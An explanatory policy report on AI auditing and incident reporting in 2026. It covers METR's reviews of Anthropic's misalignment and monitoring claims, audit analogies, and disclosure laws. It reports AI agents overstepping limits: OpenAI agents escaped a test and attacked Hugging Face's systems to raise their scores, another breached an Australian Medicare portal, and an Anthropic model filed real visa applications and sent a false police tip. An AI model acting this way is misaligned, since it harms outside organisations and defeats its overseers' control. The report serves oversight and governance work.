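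Under a different proposal, states would license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to assess AI companies. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate such bodies and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. It did not pass that year. California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not require an audit.

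Licensed verifiers could update their methods faster than a legislature can change the law, and the state could revoke a careless verifier's licence. The legal protection that comes with a certificate would also persuade developers to take part. But if developers could choose their verifier, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one, and a poor certificate would then make it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit.

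Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also plans to propose how governments could support, fund and protect the independence of evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its target date for the proposal is 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

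### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times with different kinds of access. It had very little access for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

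The section under review concerned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. These include claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. A reviewer can therefore accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the reasons for it.

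Jurkovic and colleagues did roughly that. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included only in the internal version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

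They had only the report, so they could judge whether the argument held together and whether the public version gave too favourable an impression, but not whether the internal report was complete. They also could not watch the monitoring in operation or test a model themselves. On AVERI's scale, this was arguably less than AAL-1. Their conclusion may also soon be out of date. If the risk was low because the models lacked certain abilities, it has to be assessed again for each more capable model.

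Earlier reviews had drawn on more evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it shared an unredacted report in March and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An outside review can get a weak argument corrected, though this does not make the model safer.

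Even with access to a model, an outside evaluation may still be shallow. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release and ran a small number of tests. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, along with background evidence on earlier models. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

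On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can no longer veto findings, but it can still require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

METR published the first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement was more useful than a general complaint about weak evidence because Anthropic had set the threshold itself.

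The accompanying assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Greater access therefore informed METR more than the public, who could not check most of the best evidence behind its conclusions.

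*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR is too small and too close to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its willingness to publish criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can say that a safeguard is inadequate but cannot order Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the bank examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have a regulator's legal powers.

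### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so unlike most certifiers, it had no fee to lose by being critical. The best evidence on whether such fees matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

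- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of a proper audit.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which honest measurements would be unlikely to produce. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator changed its rules to assign auditors at random.

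The trial shows that the profession became much more honest when its incentives changed, while still measuring the same kind of pollution in the same state. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

Copying this for AI would require a central fund, perhaps from a levy on developers, and a public body to assign the auditors. Random assignment also needs several competent auditors, and few organisations can yet assess a frontier model. Repeating the measurements would be even harder. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney, but a second team checking METR's conclusions would need the same access to Anthropic's systems and might reasonably interpret the evidence differently. Random assignment is more practical for a standard like AIUC-1, where another tester can repeat the same attacks on the same agent.

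An evaluator that refuses payment from a company may still worry about losing the access it depends on, and embedded staff may come to share their hosts' assumptions. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that a forum of evaluators has proposed its own minimum conditions on access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

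A certificate can also fail when the certifier has done broadly what the rules required. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in Europe with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997. PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved gel and hid the evidence from auditors. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announced in advance, and never inspected the implants or the company's business records.

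French surgeons began reporting unusual numbers of ruptures. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then roughly 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants. The purchase records alone might have exposed the fraud, because they would have shown that the company bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

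In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence of a problem. The rules had already begun to change in September 2013, when the European Commission recommended unannounced audits and introduced joint inspections of the certifiers themselves. The EU's current medical device regulation, which took effect in May 2021, requires a surprise audit at least once every five years. This binding rule came 11 years after the French inspection.

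The PIP case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat study that fees corrupt auditors, because the failure can be explained without assuming that TÜV Rheinland knew of the fraud. It is better evidence of the limits of auditing procedures. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could be misled in the same way if they read a developer's policy on approving models but never compared it with a list of the models actually running.

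### How certificates for IT security cross borders

A supplier that sells its refund agent in several countries will not want a separate certificate for each. Governments faced this problem with firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. In 1998, five of them agreed to recognise each other's security certificates under a shared method called the Common Criteria. About 30 countries now take part, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, but not China. Some issue certificates, while others only accept them.

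For a firewall, the process begins with a protection profile, a document listing the threats a type of product must resist and the security functions it needs. The maker then writes a security target, which identifies the exact version and settings it wants certified. A licensed laboratory tests that version. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which the other members recognise without repeating the tests. Members also check each other's certification authorities periodically and can remove a weak one.

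The members limit which of each other's certificates they recognise. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and recognition originally covered the first four. Since 2014 it has covered only the first two, unless the laboratory used a profile that the members developed together. A group of European countries agreed to recognise higher levels among themselves. Governments can also refuse recognition for national security reasons.

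Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate in October 2002 under a profile written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 and Windows XP computers on the open internet, where that assumption did not hold. The certificate was accurate for the conditions it covered, but many people used the product outside them.

Updates have been a persistent problem. If a change is small, the maker submits an analysis of its effects and the authority can extend the certificate. A major change needs a new evaluation. Customers who install an urgent security patch before this process finishes may be running an uncertified version, but waiting leaves them with a certified version that has a known flaw.

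A similar arrangement for AI would need a profile for each use. A profile for refund agents could list the attacks to try, the largest payment an agent may make without a person's approval, and the number of test conversations. Laboratories in Singapore and Germany would have to get similar results from the same agent. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. She also pointed out that the software around a model can let a weaker one outperform a stronger one. The profile would therefore have to specify the whole agent, which may include a model the supplier rents from another company and does not control.

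Recognizing foreign assessments can't settle differences in law. A refund agent that treats customers differently by age might be lawful in one country but not in another, so an authority could accept a foreign laboratory's measurements and still apply its own limit. The EU AI Act allows assessors from outside the Union to do the work of notified bodies only if the EU has an agreement with their country.

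Frontier audits also raise a problem of confidentiality. METR has shown that one evaluator can work with competing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but these are all American companies that chose to take part. A government may be unwilling to let foreign auditors examine models it considers important to national security. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 for checking an agreement between the United States and China, which do not even share the Common Criteria arrangement for firewalls.

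### Would a shared AI certificate help?

A shared certificate would help smaller buyers most. A retailer cannot test a refund agent against thousands of tricks, and each supplier now answers similar questions from many customers. One good set of tests would cost less than many superficial ones. The scheme's owner could also make incident reports a condition of certification and add each new trick they reveal to every supplier's tests. That would give smaller AI companies something like the nuclear industry's shared screening of events, which no single retailer could set up.

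The main objection is that buyers would rely on the certificate for more than the tests covered. A supplier could use it to promote a new model, a new use or a fairness claim that no assessor had examined. Once customers required the certificate, suppliers might also design agents to pass the known tests and give less attention to other failures. Keeping the test questions secret would reduce this problem but make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests were any good.

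For an agent with a narrow job, the benefits probably outweigh these risks, provided the certificate names the version and the task and expires after a significant change. Wrongly paid refunds, for example, are cheap, frequent and easy to count, so experience would soon show whether certified agents did better than others.

Claims about catastrophic risk have none of those advantages, and a single verdict would leave out much of what an auditor learns. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but doubted whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A simple certificate would have shown only a pass, and a buyer would not have learned of that doubt.

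## Incidents at frontier AI developers in 2026 and the official response

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned harm that had not happened. In 2026, however, models at several frontier developers got out of their test environments and acted on other organisations' computers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported in July that no law governed the security of models a company runs internally. Others could therefore learn from these failures only if the developers noticed and disclosed them.

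### How long the affected organisations waited

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had attacked its internal systems over a weekend. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own models. According to Booth, they had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test to find material that would raise their scores. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in for several days.

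The direct damage was limited. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered a small number of code repositories and gained permission to change them, but that Hugging Face says it released no software with an unauthorised change. The permission to change code was arguably the most worrying part, because many developers build on Hugging Face's software and could have installed an altered version.

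OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the test. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping at that time and let the evaluation continue. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

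Hugging Face asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and for $100 million worth of computing. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face then published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, while OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its own statement. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

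In the second case, the victim learned of the breach much later. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both judgements are reasonable, and the small effects don't excuse the delay, because the owner of a health database needs to check for itself what an intruder saw.

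In the third case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications and disclosed them publicly in October, about five months after the first ones.

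Anthropic also disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A legal deadline that started when the company became aware would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most, whereas better monitoring could have shortened it by two months.

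These are the cases that developers found and published. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July breach as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. As with reports on medical devices, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these figures.

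### The White House demand and the ten practices

In early October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. Developers did not yet have a settled procedure for reporting incidents. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing one.

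On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks, published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The advice is voluntary and mainly concerns developers that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It sets out ten practices in five stages.

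| Stage | Practices | Relevance to the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Staff and organisational readiness, including a way for outsiders to report problems | Hugging Face could have used such a channel only once it suspected a particular developer |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Checks that the monitors work and are secure | Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip |
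| Respond | 5. Collection and analysis of evidence. 6. Shutdown of unwanted activity | OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the signs in late May |
| Recover | 7. Verified and stronger containment before agents resume work | A developer would need evidence that its correction worked before restarting a test |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties. 9. Notice to government. 10. Public information | Australia waited about three months to hear of the Medicare breach |

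The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "advanced AI". As recently as May, NIST staff used "AI" throughout their workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Johnson calls "super intelligence" the government's preferred term. In the practices, the term does not mean that a system has passed human ability in general.

The document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but must serve to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the result primarily as a control incident.

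The visa applications fit this definition well, although they involved no hacking. An agent can also cause a control incident without affecting anyone outside the company. If the activity on the message board that OpenAI's team saw in late May was significant, it would probably have qualified on its own, giving OpenAI a reason to report it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose a network filter blocks an agent's attempt to open an outside website. Whether that is a near miss depends on how easily the agent could have got past the filter, so two developers might reasonably disagree.

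The definitions leave much to the developer's judgement. The agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant". They ask each company to set its own severity scores and list a fuller treatment of such scores as future work. In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents as involving actions "with real-world impacts", which could exclude the purely internal events that the joint document covers. A company that relied on the press release might report much less than one that read the definition.

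The practices are more specific about oversight, and Johnson highlights their warning against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that frontier developers did almost exactly that, because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies also want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, and they recommend more use of independent outside auditors.

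Critics quoted by Johnson ask why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so heavily on METR and Redwood instead of established security firms. An incident-response company may be better at tracing an intrusion, but METR has more experience of how models behave, so a major investigation probably needs both. The limits of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach alarmed Jackson and Ford more than its findings did. An official investigator like the NTSB doesn't need the company's invitation. CyberScoop has reported on a bill in Congress that would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI.

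### Which laws covered the Hugging Face breach?

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require frontier developers to report some incidents. They differ in which models they cover, how serious the harm must be and how soon the developer must report the incident.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's financial regulator |
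| Events | Serious incidents | "Critical safety incidents" of four kinds | Broadly the same kinds as in California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In force in July 2026 | Yes, since August 2025, although the Commission's power to impose fines began in August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
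| Hugging Face breach | Probably reportable, with some doubt about the model | Probably not reportable | Not yet in force, and probably not reportable under the final text |

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models is separate from Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. It applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The harm to Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to count as a serious incident under the Act. But the case is much closer to a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model, which signatories to the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, have five days to report.

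It is less certain that the EU law covered the model. OpenAI says a research model it used only internally was primarily responsible. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble says that a developer's own model does not count as on the market if its internal use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that a test of an unreleased model fits that exception. A regulator could reply that the developer tests models to build products, and that breaking into another company's systems may well affect people's rights. If models already on sale also took part, the duty to report would be easier to establish.

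Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI rightly told the AI Office about the breach, but the legal duty to report should not depend on whether the escaped model resembles a product. An unreleased model can be more capable than anything the company sells, and it may have fewer safeguards.

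California's SB 53 covers internal models more clearly but excludes most of the harm they are likely to cause. Booth reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53's definition is somewhat wider. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and even a single injury if a developer loses control of a model or someone steals the model's weights. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

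Only SB 53's deception category could plausibly have applied to the Hugging Face incident. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI would still have had to decide that its models had deceived it and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Some safety researchers would say that 700 agents attacking a company showed this. A company lawyer could argue just as confidently that the agents attacked only to get a better test score, and the lawyer's view would determine whether California received a report.

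Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the version New York's legislature passed would have required disclosure. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the higher threshold in the final law. The earlier version counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as a reportable incident if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That would have strengthened the case for a report, though a developer could still have disputed the risk.

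The Medicare and visa cases were even less likely to reach the American thresholds, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but an organisation can do so only if it knows that a model caused its problem.

### What research recommends

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim (2025) studied how other industries handle such choices in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They first reviewed earlier research and identified seven features that distinguish one reporting system from another:

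- the policy goal
- who sends and who receives the reports
- the types of incident
- whether harm must have occurred, or a risk is enough
- how the authorities enforce reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

Wei and Heim then compared nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Such case studies can show how a design works and where it fails, but not how many accidents it prevented. Wei and Heim therefore explain when a design choice is more or less appropriate, and do not recommend a single design for AI.

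Some incident reporting systems are run by regulators, and others by government agencies without regulatory powers. American aviation has both. Pilots can describe their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, cannot take away their licences. INPO plays a similar role in the nuclear industry. Using one channel both to learn from mistakes and to enforce rules is harder, because the official who needs a frank account of a mistake may also decide the punishment.

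Wei and Heim also distinguish mandatory thresholds, which determine the events companies must report, from voluntary channels, which can collect the smaller events below those thresholds. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the agency's May workshop, makes a related distinction between the routine exchange of safety lessons and an official notice after a qualifying event.

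*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, makes more direct recommendations. According to Hoefer, it recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and that governments find ways to encourage early and candid reports. The Hugging Face case supports both recommendations. The signs in late May appeared before any outside organisation was harmed, so a rule that required reports only after harm would have missed the best opportunity to prevent it.

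Near-miss reporting could also overwhelm the agencies that receive the reports. If developers' researchers are right that thousands of escapes may have happened in one summer, the agencies would need staff to find the few that revealed a new danger. American nuclear operators gave that job to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A workable reporting system for AI might require prompt reports of serious control incidents, monthly totals for the rest, and closer study of a random sample of near misses.

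### Candour and liability

A useful incident report includes what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguard they had neglected. Hoefer points out that the same details can help someone sue the company. A prosecutor or regulator could use them too. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to write less down.

Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue and called for "radical transparency", according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Few other victims are in a position to do the same. If an agent exposed a patient's medical records, the patient might need the developer's records to prove what happened. Complete legal protection for anything in an incident report would encourage developers to be candid, but it would make it harder for that patient to prove their case.

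The legal bar on using the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits is a better compromise, because victims' families can still prove the facts with other evidence. A law for AI could likewise keep a developer's analysis of its mistakes out of court while leaving the original logs available to anyone with a claim. The law could also withdraw this protection from a company that reported late or left out something important.

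Voluntary reporting can also put the most open company at a disadvantage, as it did the airline that left the FAA's data programme. OpenAI's 19 published cases could make it look worse than a developer that checks less carefully and so has less to publish. A compulsory rule reduces this disadvantage by making competitors disclose similar events.

Requiring companies to report incidents doesn't guarantee honesty, as Cruise's incomplete crash reports showed. It also has little effect on events that a company hasn't noticed. The best arrangement would probably combine a duty to monitor, a duty to report serious incidents, and protected voluntary reports of near misses. The federal practices cover all three subjects, but none is mandatory.

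### Public databases and confidential reports

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, went online in 2020. It contains more than 1,000 incidents that volunteers and editors have gathered mostly from news reports. The OECD also runs a public monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. In 2025 the OECD published a common format for describing incidents so that countries could combine their records.

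These databases are useful to researchers and to companies that want to know how similar products have failed, but they depend largely on what journalists hear about. The attack on Hugging Face became news within days, whereas no journalist could have reported the May visa applications until somebody outside Anthropic knew of them. The number of entries can also rise because the press is more interested or AI is more widely used, even if systems fail at the same rate.

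Confidential reports can contain the logs and internal explanations that a news story lacks. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. Readers may still be able to identify the companies, because there are so few frontier developers. The first summary may contain almost nothing, because the threshold for reporting is so high.

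Full publication also has drawbacks. Describing how an agent got past a safeguard could help an attacker or teach another model to do it, and METR has already had to leave out evidence that Anthropic considered useful to competitors. Still, the investigation by METR and Redwood showed how much a developer can publish. Other companies could learn from it that hundreds of agents might cooperate, and search their own records for similar activity. A sensible rule would let investigators withhold technical details for a limited time but require them to publish the consequences, the dates and the general type of failure.

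### Guidance so far, but no new standard

By early December 2026 the incidents had led to investigations, corrections inside companies and official advice, but the shared standards had not changed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces NIST IR 8621, a report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. Its list of future work includes updating SP 800-61 (NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents), collecting evidence, and deciding which responsibilities belong to the developer, the deployer and the user.

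Even the federal advice was only partly a response to the incidents. NIST held its workshop on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, because the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for better preparation. The summer's incidents probably made the work more urgent and influenced its focus on testing.

OpenAI has made or promised more specific corrections. The plan in its technical report includes stronger network protections for research, more monitoring, regular security tests, changes to evaluation and a central process for responding to incidents. OpenAI also says in the report that its commercial products' safeguards would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. Extending the existing safeguards to that system should therefore help, but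 the plan applies only to OpenAI, and competitors with the same gap don't have to close it.

No incident had yet led to a binding condition for releasing a model. The seventh federal practice comes closest: developers should verify containment before letting agents resume work. But it applies only to restarting a test, and companies can ignore it without penalty. Information Age reported that Australia's government was planning stricter AI rules after the Medicare breach, but these were not yet in force.

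The lack of a new standard less than five months after the Hugging Face breach is not surprising. The FAA took almost five years to issue its first general fuel-tank rule after TWA 800. A late rule can still protect many airline passengers because airliners stay in service for decades, but by the time a standard based on the summer's incidents appears, the developers may be testing models several generations newer.

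The EU's code of practice has a faster mechanism, which requires a signatory to reassess its own safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk from one of its models is unacceptable. After a single failure, a company could therefore have to review the rules under which it approved its other models. The company itself decides whether the incident was serious enough and carries out the review, so the AI Office would have to check both.
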